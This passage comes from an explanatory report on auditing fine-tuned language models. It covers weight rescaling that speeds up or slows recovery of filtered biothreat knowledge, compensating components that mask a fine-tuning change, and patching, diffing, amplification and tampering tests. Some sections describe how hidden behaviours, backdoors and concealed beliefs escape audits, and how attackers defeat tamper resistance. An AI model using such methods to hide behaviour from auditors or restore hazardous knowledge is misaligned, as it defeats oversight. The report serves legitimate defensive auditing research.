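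While the weights stay fixed and the arithmetic is exact, no unfamiliar text, jailbreak or automated search can expose a function-preserving change. Real computers round their results, but this usually matters very little. When Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled several language models, the only test in which any predictions changed was on one layer of GPT-2 Large, where the most likely next token changed 0.0492% of the time. (Rounding the weights themselves to a few bits can separate the versions much more.)

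### What one training step does

Now suppose someone trains both versions of the toy model on one example, where x = 1 and the output should be 2. The loss is ½(y − 2)². Plain gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the slope of the loss, in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope for u is (y − 2)·v, and the slope for v is (y − 2)·u. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives:

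| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| u and v before | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Change in u | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| Change in v | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| u and v after | 1.1 and 1.1 | 2.05 and 0.7 |
| New function | y = 1.21x | y = 1.435x |

The two models computed the same function before the step but different functions after it. The rescaled model moved about twice as far towards the target.

Doubling u and halving v makes u learn as if its learning rate were four times lower, and v as if its rate were four times higher. Halving v halves the slope for u, so u moves half as far. Because u is also twice as large, a change of any given size is half as large relative to u.

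Kim gives an exact formula. If someone multiplies u by c and divides v by c, one step with learning rate η changes the product uv by

−η(c²U + V/c²) + η² × (slope for u) × (slope for v)

where U is u times the slope for v, V is v times the slope for u, and all the values come from the original version. In the toy example, U and V are both −1, so c = 2 gives 0.1 × (4 + 0.25) + 0.01 = 0.435, as in the table. The change has no upper limit. At c = 10 the product would jump from 1 to about 11, far past the target of 2, so rescaling can disrupt training as well as speed it up.

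*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. Suppose all the weights form one vector θ, and replacing θ with Aθ, for some invertible matrix A, never changes the loss. Then, at every step of training, gradient descent on the new weights is equivalent to gradient descent on the old ones with each gradient multiplied by A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ, so the change acts like a different step size in each direction. For attention, it divides the query weights' learning rate by α² and multiplies the key weights' rate by α².

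Some function-preserving changes have no such effect. If A is a rotation, A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ is the identity matrix, so rotating the residual stream, as in Elhage and colleagues' example, makes no difference to plain gradient descent, however long training lasts.

The exact version of the earlier medical example behaves similarly. In that example, fine-tuning adds pa − ca to the score, with p = c = 2. The slopes for p and c depend on a and on the model's error, not on their current values. If training adjusts only these two coefficients, each step shifts the score by the same amount as it would with p = c = 0. To separate the models, something would have to change p and c unequally, as weight decay can.

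The results also depend on the optimiser. The size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the slope. In the toy example, its first step would take the original product to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the rescaled one to 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26, a much smaller difference than with plain gradient descent. But because Adam treats each weight separately, rotations that make no difference to plain gradient descent can change its results.

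### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues tested rescaling on two models from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. The natural explanation is that the filtered models had to learn the material from the beginning.

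Rosati and colleagues rescaled the query and key weights in every head of both the unfiltered model and the one with the stronger filter. They then trained all the weights on multiple-choice questions from WMDP-bio, a test of knowledge related to biological threats. Training lasted 293 updates of plain gradient descent, with four questions per update. They ran each version three times, changing only the order of the questions.

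| Model | α | Updates to reach 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 100, 125, 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225, 225, 250 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150, 150, 175 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125, 125, 150 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the unfiltered model raised the median number of updates it needed to reach 60% training accuracy from 125 to 225. The original filtered model needed only 150, even though the unfiltered model had trained on everything the filter removed. Rescaling the filtered model lowered its median to 125, the same as the original unfiltered model's.

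The slowdown is the clearer result because it appeared in all three runs. Rosati and colleagues checked accuracy only every 25 updates, so the filtered model's improvement from 150 to 125 updates is the smallest they could have detected. The filtered model still answered fewer new questions correctly than the original unfiltered model, 54 out of 100 compared with 60.

They don't explain why one rescaling slowed training and the other sped it up. At α = 1/24, the query weights train as if their learning rate were 576 times higher. Training may have overshot, as the toy model does at c = 10. If so, an attacker could recover some of the lost speed by lowering the learning rate.

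The experiment by Rosati and colleagues doesn't establish their introduction's suggestion that filtering may do little or nothing to slow an attacker once weight scaling is taken into account. An attacker can choose α, so the fair comparison is between the version of each model that learns fastest. The researchers ran the filtered model at α = 8 but not the unfiltered one. If rescaling speeds up the unfiltered model too, the filtered model could still be slower to learn. Their discussion more carefully presents the result as a limit on what can be certified, not on the usefulness of filtering.

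The attack was also narrow, with three runs per version, one learning rate, one budget and no adaptive optimiser. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks used about 34 times as many steps. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have published a reply.

### Would tuning the attack remove the difference?

Some differences in training speed disappear if the attacker chooses a better learning rate. Rosati and colleagues show this with a small classifier on top of a frozen language model. They multiplied the classifier's input by a scale s and set the trainable weights to zero, so the output before training was the same for every s. The median run reached 70% accuracy after one update at s = 1 and after 306 updates at s = 0.02. Multiplying the learning rate by 1/s², which is 2,500 for s = 0.02, would make that version train exactly like the one at s = 1.

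Query–key rescaling is harder to undo by changing the learning rate because it makes some weights train faster and others slower, while a single rate usually applies to all. In a small BERT model after unlearning, rescaling with α = 32 cut recovery from 280 updates to 25. Rosati and colleagues tried three learning rates for each version and reported the fastest result. But they ran this comparison only once, and the highest rate was best for both versions, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap.

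In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also tune the attack separately for each model, choosing the learning rate and schedule that recover the unwanted knowledge with the fewest tokens. Their largest model, trained on filtered data with periodic steps to suppress medical knowledge, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone. Tuning the attack makes it less likely that an overall difference in step size explains the gap, though the weights' relative scales could still contribute.

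### Removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

Rosati and colleagues mainly tested the idea that if a model no longer contains harmful information, recovery must take an attacker many updates. They define information as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, such as a model's output and the correct answer. A function-preserving change leaves mutual information the same but can change the recovery time. Any minimum recovery time based on mutual information alone must therefore hold for the fastest-recovering version an attacker could reach.

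Such a guarantee might still be useful if even the fastest version were slow. They rule this out with an example that needs only two weights:

y = a·b·x

Here x is either −1 or 1, and the correct output is x. One model has a = 0 and b = 1, and the other has a = b = 0, so both output 0 for every input. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes a from 0 to 1 in the first model, which then answers every input correctly. In the second model, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which is zero, so gradient descent never changes either weight.

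Rosati and colleagues conclude that information content at release isn't enough by itself to guarantee slow recovery. A guarantee also requires a bound on how quickly the attack can change the model.

A developer also cannot rely on making the weights hard to train. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed a way to rewrite weights that slows later training when nobody tries to get around it. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger.

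### Other uses of the weights

Pruning, which removes components so that a model needs fewer computing resources, can also make models with identical outputs behave differently. Kim tested a common method that removes the attention heads with the smallest gradients, using two rescaled versions of a language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The method removed 22 heads from each version, but four of the 22 differed. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 94.84% and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

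Someone who holds copies of a model's weights from before and after unlearning can also use them to recover private training data. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) found that changing an image model's weights in ways meant to preserve its predictions made the unlearned images harder to reconstruct. This matters more for privacy than for hidden behaviour, and the paper's main method preserves the predictions only approximately.

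### Is real compensation ever exact?

Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a function-preserving change by accident. In the toy model, raising u and lowering v so that uv stays the same doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent has almost no tendency to move in that direction. An auditor is more likely to find such a change where someone made it deliberately. Kim notes, for example, that some compression tools rescale neighbouring layers before rounding their weights.

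Ordinary models also have some imbalance between paired weights. In eight public models, Kim found that equalising the sizes of the paired weights required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. By the α² rule, this would change the effective learning rates by a factor of less than 1.5, compared with factors of 64 and 576 in the Deep Ignorance experiment. Balancing both models this way before comparing them removes differences due only to rescaling, but not those due to rotation.

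Compensation that comes from training usually fits one of the weaker categories in Zhao and colleagues' survey. Some changes preserve a model's output only on particular inputs, as in the original medical example with the Welsh question. Others preserve only its average performance on one kind of data, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the two models may then perform differently on other data. Self-repair is usually incomplete even on ordinary prompts, and the refusal that returned in most of Glass and colleagues' models was also incomplete.

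An auditor who sees identical answers on every test prompt shouldn't assume that the models give exactly the same output on every input. If the algebra of the weights proves that they do, the auditor can stop looking for a prompt on which they differ, but only while the weights stay fixed.

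## How can an auditor find what is cancelling the change?

The obvious test is to undo the change by copying the base model's activation into the changed component, then check whether the fine-tuned model's answers change. This works for the trained offset in the toy example, because the compensator keeps subtracting 2 after the changed component's +2 is gone. It fails if the compensator reacts to the changed component's output. Undoing the change then removes both contributions, so the score stays the same, just as it would if the change had never mattered.

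Testing other components one at a time can also miss the compensator, because several components may produce an effect together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports this for induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In GPT-2 Large, ablating the five clearest induction heads removed only 3.6% of the benefit the model gets from seeing a random sequence a second time. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a much larger group of related heads, 443 of the model's 1,024, removed 97.1% of that benefit. Ablating the same number of other heads removed only 2.9%, so the number of heads alone doesn't explain the loss.

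The result can also depend on the direction of the test. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small with pairs of prompts, one normal and one in which no name appears twice. Copying one name mover head's activation from the normal prompt into the other raised the correct name's lead by 2.575 logits. Copying in the opposite direction, which removes the head's normal contribution while the rest of the model works normally, lowered the lead by only 0.294. An auditor should therefore try both removing the change from the fine-tuned model and inserting it into the base model.

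### Freezing later components

An auditor can measure the changed component's direct effect by freezing the later components so that they can't react. The auditor first runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt and saves the output of every later component. They then run the prompt again, replacing the changed component's activation with the base model's and forcing each later component to repeat its saved output. Any difference in the score comes from the changed component alone. A third run, with the same replacement but no freezing, gives the total effect.

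If the compensator in the toy example reacts to the changed component, undoing the change with later components frozen lowers the score by 2, because the compensator keeps subtracting 2. Without freezing, the score does not change. This difference shows that later components are reacting. With a trained offset, the score falls by 2 in both cases, because the offset depends on the text and not on the changed component.

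The auditor can then freeze one suspect at a time to find out which component is responsible. Gong and colleagues measure a component's share of the repair as

repair = score after the ablation − score after the ablation with that component frozen

In the name-copying task, ablating the three name movers raised the backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, which is why the model still performed so well. Freezing the eight known backups at their normal outputs reduced the correct name's lead by 0.57 logits. Freezing eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, but the result varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero.

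If the auditor freezes everything, a component that works only by feeding later components looks irrelevant, because those later components can't respond. Freezing only the components suspected of cancelling the change avoids this. The auditor should also try holding the normalisation divisor at its original value, because otherwise rescaling can be mistaken for a response from another component.

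### Removing components together

Ablating or undoing two components together shows whether the effect of one depends on the other:

interaction = joint effect − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measured this quantity in a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter model and found sizeable interactions between components in different layers.

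In the toy example, undoing both changes returns the score to the base model's, so the joint effect is 0. With a trained offset, undoing the changed component alone gives −2 and undoing the compensator alone gives +2, so the interaction is 0 − (−2) − 2 = 0. If the compensator instead reacts to the change, the separate effects are 0 and +2, and the interaction is −2. Joint tests are therefore most useful for finding reactions, since separate tests can already reveal an offset if the auditor happens to try the right components.

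Testing every pair of components takes many runs, since 1,000 components make about 500,000 pairs. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, needs far fewer. The researcher starts with a set of components they already want to study, measures every other component's effect with that set present and again with it removed, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows. In the name-copying task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. Single ablation did so 60% of the time, not much better than guessing, and the best gradient-based score from the intact model did so 67% of the time.

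The ranking was much less reliable elsewhere. It agreed with the measured repair better than chance in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

An auditor would also have to adapt the method, because it looks for backups that matter more once another component is removed. A compensator that reacts to a fine-tuning change should matter less once the auditor undoes that change, because it has nothing left to cancel. The auditor should therefore rank components by how much their effect changes in either direction. A trained offset wouldn't stand out in either ranking, because undoing it moves the score by 2 whether or not the changed component is present.

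An auditor can use the weights to help narrow the search. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that a core neuron writes with the directions that later units read. Units with a closer match tended to respond more strongly to the neuron, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across their 81 units. The comparison doesn't show whether a unit opposes the neuron or reinforces it, and it would miss a compensator that reads a separate property of the text.

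Ablating more components can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads known to perform the name-copying task reduced the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads in the model reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped when the 26 were intact, but pushed towards the wrong name when the 26 were ablated. An auditor who ablated all the heads at once would underestimate how much the 26 contribute.

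### A two-by-two test

The auditor has both models, so they can also insert each change into the base model separately. This takes four versions of the base model: unchanged, with only the changed component's new weights, with only the compensator's new weights, and with both. The table gives each version's score relative to the unchanged base model for the ordinary painkiller question, where a = b = 1. The last column shows the result of testing the changed component again with later components frozen at their base-model outputs.

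| What cancels the change | Base | Changed component only | Compensator's change only | Both | Changed component only, later components frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained offset | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Trained reaction | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Self-repair already in the base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Nothing, because the output doesn't use the change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trained offset subtracts 2 even in the base model, where it has nothing to cancel. A trained reaction does nothing there until the auditor also inserts the changed component. With self-repair, the base model cancels the change without any new weights, so all four scores are 0. An irrelevant change also gives four zeros, and only freezing distinguishes it from self-repair. Real self-repair is usually incomplete, so the second score would rarely be exactly 0.

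The auditor needs to copy weights here, not saved activations. In the fine-tuned model, a trained reaction produces an activation that lowers the score on this question by 2. Inserting that saved activation into the base model would also lower the score by 2, even though the changed component isn't there, so the reaction would look like an offset.

The results also depend on the prompt. A question about the weather, with a = b = 0, gives all zeros. For the Welsh question about painkillers, with a = 1 and b = 0, the trained offset, which doesn't detect the subject without the English terms, gives 0, +2, 0, +2. The trained reaction still gives 0, +2, 0, 0.

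Real results may fall between these patterns. If the four scores were 0, +2, −1, 0, half of the cancellation would be an offset and half a reaction. The interaction gives the size of the reaction:

both − changed component only − compensator only + base = 0 − 2 − (−1) + 0 = −1

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a formula of the same form, but they compare two prompts in one model instead of two sets of weights.

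The right follow-up depends on the pattern. A trained offset is the most vulnerable to unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. A trained reaction should be more reliable on these inputs, but later training could still weaken it. Self-repair may survive later training best, because the base model probably uses the same weights for other things, but nobody seems to have tested this. Its known weakness is that it works unevenly from token to token.

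If the auditor hasn't found the compensator, they can treat all the other weights that fine-tuning changed as the compensator and run the same test. They could then narrow the search by splitting those weights in half, finding which half cancels the change, and splitting that half again. This can go wrong when one half contains two changes that cancel each other.

Glass and colleagues' experiment with refusal comes close to a two-by-two test. Supervised training raised SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79% in the unedited model (about 0.9 in log-odds) and from 4% to 62% in the edited one (about 3.7). That looks more like a reaction than a fixed offset. However, the two training runs started from different weights and so made different changes. A proper test would require taking the weight changes that training made to the edited model and adding them to the unedited one.

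### When there are too many components to patch

Exact patching takes a separate run for each component. If every neuron counts once per token, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all of their effects at once:

estimated effect = change in activation × slope of the output

A single backward pass through the model gives the slope for every component. Researchers normally measure the change in activation between two prompts, but an auditor would measure it between the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt.

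Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that these estimates can miss important components when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 2 to the output directly and later components subtract 1.9 in response, so the true total is 0.1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the estimated total is 2 − 1.995 = 0.005, one twentieth of the true total.

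An improved method called AtP* addresses this by blocking the slopes that pass through one layer and repeating the estimate for each layer in turn. When the blocked layer contains the compensator, the estimate in this example jumps from 0.005 to 2. AtP* then averages the absolute estimates over all the layers. In a model with 32 layers, that average would be about 0.07, enough to move the component up a ranking. The separate estimates are more useful to an auditor than the average, because the auditor can look for the compensator in the layer where the estimate jumps.

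Kramár and colleagues showed the improvement on three neurons in Pythia-12B that the original method had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden its total effect, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled. Blocking layers also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation depended on the prompt.

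Zhang and Wang (2026) improve the estimates further in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They trace most of the error to the rest of the network, which responds nonlinearly to a patch. The slope describes a straight line, so it misses this curvature. The downstream curvature was almost unrelated to curvature at the patched component, which some earlier corrections relied on. Zhang and Wang's correction adds a term for the curvature of the whole downstream network. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying it in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%. They also compare the size of the curvature term with the original estimate to flag components whose estimates need correcting.

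In the second paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error, and shifted all the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave errors 17% to 26% lower than using all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates, for the same computing time. For average effects over many prompts of a factual task, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

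Both papers have the same limitation for an auditor. Their methods estimate the effect of exact patching on one component, so even a perfect estimate would be zero when a compensator reacts completely. Better estimates help find trained offsets, but finding reactions still requires freezing or joint tests. Neither method estimates interactions between components. Zhang and Wang leave those terms out because there is one for every pair, and the second paper warns that accurate estimates of separate effects don't guarantee accurate estimates of joint effects.

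### Copying attention heads from the base model

In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher patched activations from a base model into a fine-tuned model that gave bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. The researcher divided the network into 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers) and took the 200 that the adapter had altered most. They patched each one separately, kept those that clearly moved the model towards safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions, then combined them one by one. They rejected any unit that affected unrelated science questions too much.

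The search ended with 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19. Patching them raised the fine-tuned model's safe answers on 36 new medical questions from 3 to 27, close to the base model's 30, and reduced unsafe answers from 29 to 1. In a Llama model with similar training, patching 14 units raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the researcher relaxed the limit on changes to the science answers.

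How much the adapter altered a unit correlated weakly and negatively with how much that unit affected behaviour (rank correlation −0.167). An auditor who looked only at the largest weight changes could easily have picked the wrong components. The researcher individually patched only the 200 most altered units, so the correlation may not hold for the other 808.

The same experiment also showed that a logit score can exaggerate how unsafe a model has become. Adding a direction associated with the bad advice to the base model cut the lead of safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2. But only 2 of the model's 15 written answers were unsafe, compared with 1 when the researcher added a random direction of the same size.

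These samples are small and come from one run per model, and another language model judged them. The method may not work as well when fine-tuning changes all the weights. The models also gave the bad advice openly, so nothing was cancelling it. The search might miss a compensated change because it begins by discarding units that have little effect when patched alone.

### What other diffing methods would find

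An auditor can find changes by comparing two models' internals, without knowing which behaviour to test. Kassem and colleagues tried one such method, Delta-Crosscoder, on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. In every one, it found at least one direction that influenced the trained behaviour when they strengthened or weakened that direction. The best earlier crosscoder they tested succeeded on six. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of a Llama model, and no direction stood out.

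An auditor can also subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports a test of this method on 33 fine-tuned models. The researchers averaged the differences over the first few tokens of unrelated web text, then gave an AI agent words associated with those differences and text generated by amplifying them. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that lacked this information but could ask the models ten times as many questions. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed enough unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, so finding no trace is poor evidence that training changed nothing important.

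Neither project tested a known case of compensation. Both mainly compare activations in a middle layer, where the two models may already agree if the compensator acts earlier. In Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues also treat a direction as genuine only if strengthening or weakening it changes what the model writes. If a compensator reacts to that direction, it may cancel the adjustment too, and the auditor would dismiss a real change as a false alarm. Freezing later components during this check would help prevent that.

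## Which stress tests should follow, and against what controls?

The tests in the last section show what cancels a change on the prompts an auditor already has. Stress tests check whether the cancellation fails when the auditor gives the model unfamiliar inputs or alters its weights. Their results are easy to misread, because stress also harms models with no hidden change.

### Three versions of the model

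An auditor should apply every stress test to the fine-tuned model, the base model and a restored version, which is the fine-tuned model with the changed component's weights reset to their base values.

If the compensator reacts to the changed component, restoring that component is enough, because the compensator then has nothing to cancel. If the compensator is a trained offset, the auditor should restore its weights as well. In the toy example, restoring only the changed component leaves the offset subtracting 2 from the score. Suppose a stress weakens the offset from 2 to 1.2. Measured relative to the base model, the fine-tuned model's score rises from 0 to 0.8, and the restored version's rises from −2 to −1.2. Because both rise by 0.8, the comparison would wrongly suggest that the hidden change played no part.

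The numbers in this example are invented. They show how many of 1,000 dangerous requests each version complies with.

| Version | No stress | After harmless fine-tuning | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| Fine-tuned | 10 | 90 | 61 |
| Restored | 10 | 85 | 14 |

Looking only at the fine-tuned model, an auditor would worry more about further fine-tuning, which adds 80 compliant answers, than about quantization, which adds 51. But the same training adds 50 in the base model, so most of the increase is ordinary damage to refusal. It adds 75 in the restored version, so other effects of the original fine-tuning account for another 25. That leaves 5 for the hidden change, which could easily be chance. Quantization adds only 4 in the restored version, which leaves 47. The calculation is

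effect of the hidden change = rise in the fine-tuned model − rise in the restored version

The restored version can also be compared with the base model before any stress test. Mixing old and new weights can damage a model, and a restored version that already behaves oddly is a poor control.

### Broad, unfamiliar text

The test that needs the least compute runs the models on varied text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Diff Mining, for example, takes about 1,000 web texts and lists, at each of the first 30 positions, the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on those lists.

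Kocher and colleagues tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. The top-ranked tokens pointed to about a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

Other kinds of text revealed other beliefs. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. After a few hundred samples of one kind of text, an auditor would probably learn more by switching to another. Even a varied collection can miss a lot, though, and a token such as "Kotlin" (a programming language) identifies a subject but not what the model does with it. An auditor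 could also subtract the restored version's logits instead of the base model's, which would remove differences unrelated to the hidden change.

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also uses unrelated text, but it compares activations in a middle layer instead of outputs, so it could detect a change that later layers cancel. Its method, MNEME, uses about 200 million tokens to learn a dictionary of features shared by the original and fine-tuned models. A language model then describes the features that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, and the paper uses these descriptions to predict side effects.

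In two Llama models that had unlearned hazardous biology, MNEME identified 96% and 92% of the academic subjects in which the models had got worse, compared with 47% for random guessing. These figures don't count false alarms, so a method that predicted damage in every subject would score 100%. After harmless instruction training, MNEME identified 93% of the side effects, but GPT-4o identified 94% by guessing from the subject of the training alone. The paper warns that MNEME may miss narrow changes and that its results are correlational. MNEME is better for choosing which prompts to try next than for judging a change harmless.

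### Amplifying small differences

A difference in logits may be too small to affect any answer that the auditor happens to sample. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, enlarges it:

amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − base logit)

The method picks the next token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. On one unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries without amplification and about once in 30 with α = 0.3.

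In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples after 5% of a training run. Amplification with α = 20 made it comply once in 25 tries. By the end of the run, the model complied once in 100 tries without amplification. So the 50,000 refusals did not mean that the two models' logits were identical.

Suppose the changed component in the toy example adds 2 to the score and the compensator cancels 1.9 of it. If the base score is −5, the fine-tuned score is −4.9, and the chance of compliance rises only from 0.67% to 0.74%. With α = 20, the amplified score is

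−4.9 + 20 × 0.1 = −2.9

which is a 5.2% chance. If the compensator cancels all of the 2, the fine-tuned score is −5 and the amplified score is

−5 + 20 × 0 = −5

If the cancellation is exact, a larger α makes no difference because the difference it multiplies is zero. Amplification can therefore reveal only imperfect cancellation. This applies to each token separately, so a model could match the base model at the start of an answer and differ later. Amplification would then help only after ordinary sampling had reached the point where they differ.

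Goodfire's backdoor experiment depended on this kind of imperfection. The model repeated a hateful phrase when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but it also used the phrase in one of every 5,000 answers without the trigger. Amplification raised that rate to one in 50, which exposed the behaviour to testers who didn't know the trigger. The same test would have missed a backdoor that left the logits unchanged on ordinary prompts.

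To get around this, an auditor could weaken the compensator slightly before amplifying. Weakening it by 5% in the example leaves a difference of 0.1, which amplification can enlarge as before. Goodfire did not test this combination.

The value of α is hard to choose. Kocher and colleagues note that a token may be so unlikely that the α needed to produce it makes the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it measures differences without generating text from them. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a related amplification method that produces tokens too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. The method was effective on a benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviours, including when the auditor had no base model.

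Amplified answers also overstate how often a behaviour occurs. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. An auditor who finds a behaviour this way still has to test for it in the ordinary model.

### Prompts with cues from the training data

The work on conditional misalignment showed that a cue from the fine-tuning data can reveal misbehaviour that general questions miss. An auditor who has the data can use its subjects, answer formats and system prompts as cues, both separately and in combination.

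An auditor without the fine-tuning data can get some cues from the models. For example, Diff Mining turned up the word "chocolate", so an auditor could ask for recipes. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses amplified output differences to recover exact names and numbers from the fine-tuning documents. But no list of cues covers the unexpected ones, such as the harmless requests for honesty that set off misaligned answers in the inoculated models.

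### Weakening, rounding and pruning

If the auditor has located the compensator, they can weaken it in steps, multiplying its output by 0.9, then 0.8, and so on. In the toy example, with a tolerance of 0.5, the change stops being harmless once the compensator has lost more than a quarter of its strength. Testing in steps measures the safety margin, which a single pass-or-fail test would not.

The compensator probably has other functions too, so weakening it may damage the model for reasons unrelated to the hidden change. To measure that damage, the auditor can weaken the same component by the same fraction in the base and restored versions. If weakening it has no effect in any version, the auditor may have found the wrong component, or only one of several compensators.

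The auditor can test the model under quantization without knowing where the compensator is. The test should use the formats people are likely to run the model in, since a change can survive 8-bit rounding but fail at 4 bits.

Pruning is about as quick. It is worth including even if nobody plans to prune the model, because it may help predict how the model responds to prompts.

### Do changes to the weights predict failures on unseen prompts?

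*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology. Sixty-four were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight saved from each of eight unlearning methods, and one was an already published model. The paper measured how much knowledge returned under five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two kinds of tampering altered the model's internal values, one pruned 15% of the weights, and three were short fine-tuning runs, one of them on unrelated encyclopaedia text.

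OwnYourAI, a website that summarises the paper, lists how well each kind of tampering correlated with the best prompt attack on each model:

| Tampering | Correlation with the best prompt attack |
|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | 0.84 |
| Altering activations in a later layer | 0.66 |
| Altering the input embeddings | 0.58 |
| Strongest fine-tuning on biology text | −0.16 |

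The mildest changes were the best predictors. In a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper suggests that pruning could stand in for a prompt attack the tester doesn't know about. But by OwnYourAI's figures, pruning restored on average only 0.17 times as much knowledge as prompt attacks did. A small recovery after pruning is therefore not reassuring, and it is more useful to compare it with the recovery in other models.

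The strongest fine-tuning gave a rough upper limit on how much knowledge the prompt attacks could restore, though it didn't rank the models. It restored at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks in 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat, in 60 models, a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and that most of the researchers had no access to.

Results from the different prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so a fifth attack added little to the first four. Tampering tests added more new information. When Che and colleagues used four test results to predict how a model would do under its worst prompt attack, including tampering tests among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.77 to 0.83, but it didn't consistently improve predictions of the average result.

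These correlations may be less reliable than a sample of 65 models suggests, because all 65 came from one original model and most were successive stages of the same eight training runs. On a different set of biology questions, only pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text still predicted the results with any strength. Across nine models trained for refusal or compliance, there was no clear correlation with the five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

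That last result matters for a fine-tuning change hidden by refusal, because the nine models resemble that case more than the unlearned models do. For now, an auditor should search harder if pruning reveals something, but should not use pruning as a substitute for testing prompts.

### Short fine-tuning runs

The runs can be very short. For six of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested, a single training step on only non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 25 percentage points. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

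An auditor should use several harmless datasets, because the wording of the data can matter as much as the subject. One could resemble the original fine-tuning data in style, another could contain general instructions, and a third could resemble the data the developer expects customers to train on. All three model versions should be trained on the same examples in the same order, and the auditor should test them at several points in each run, since a shift may appear and then fade.

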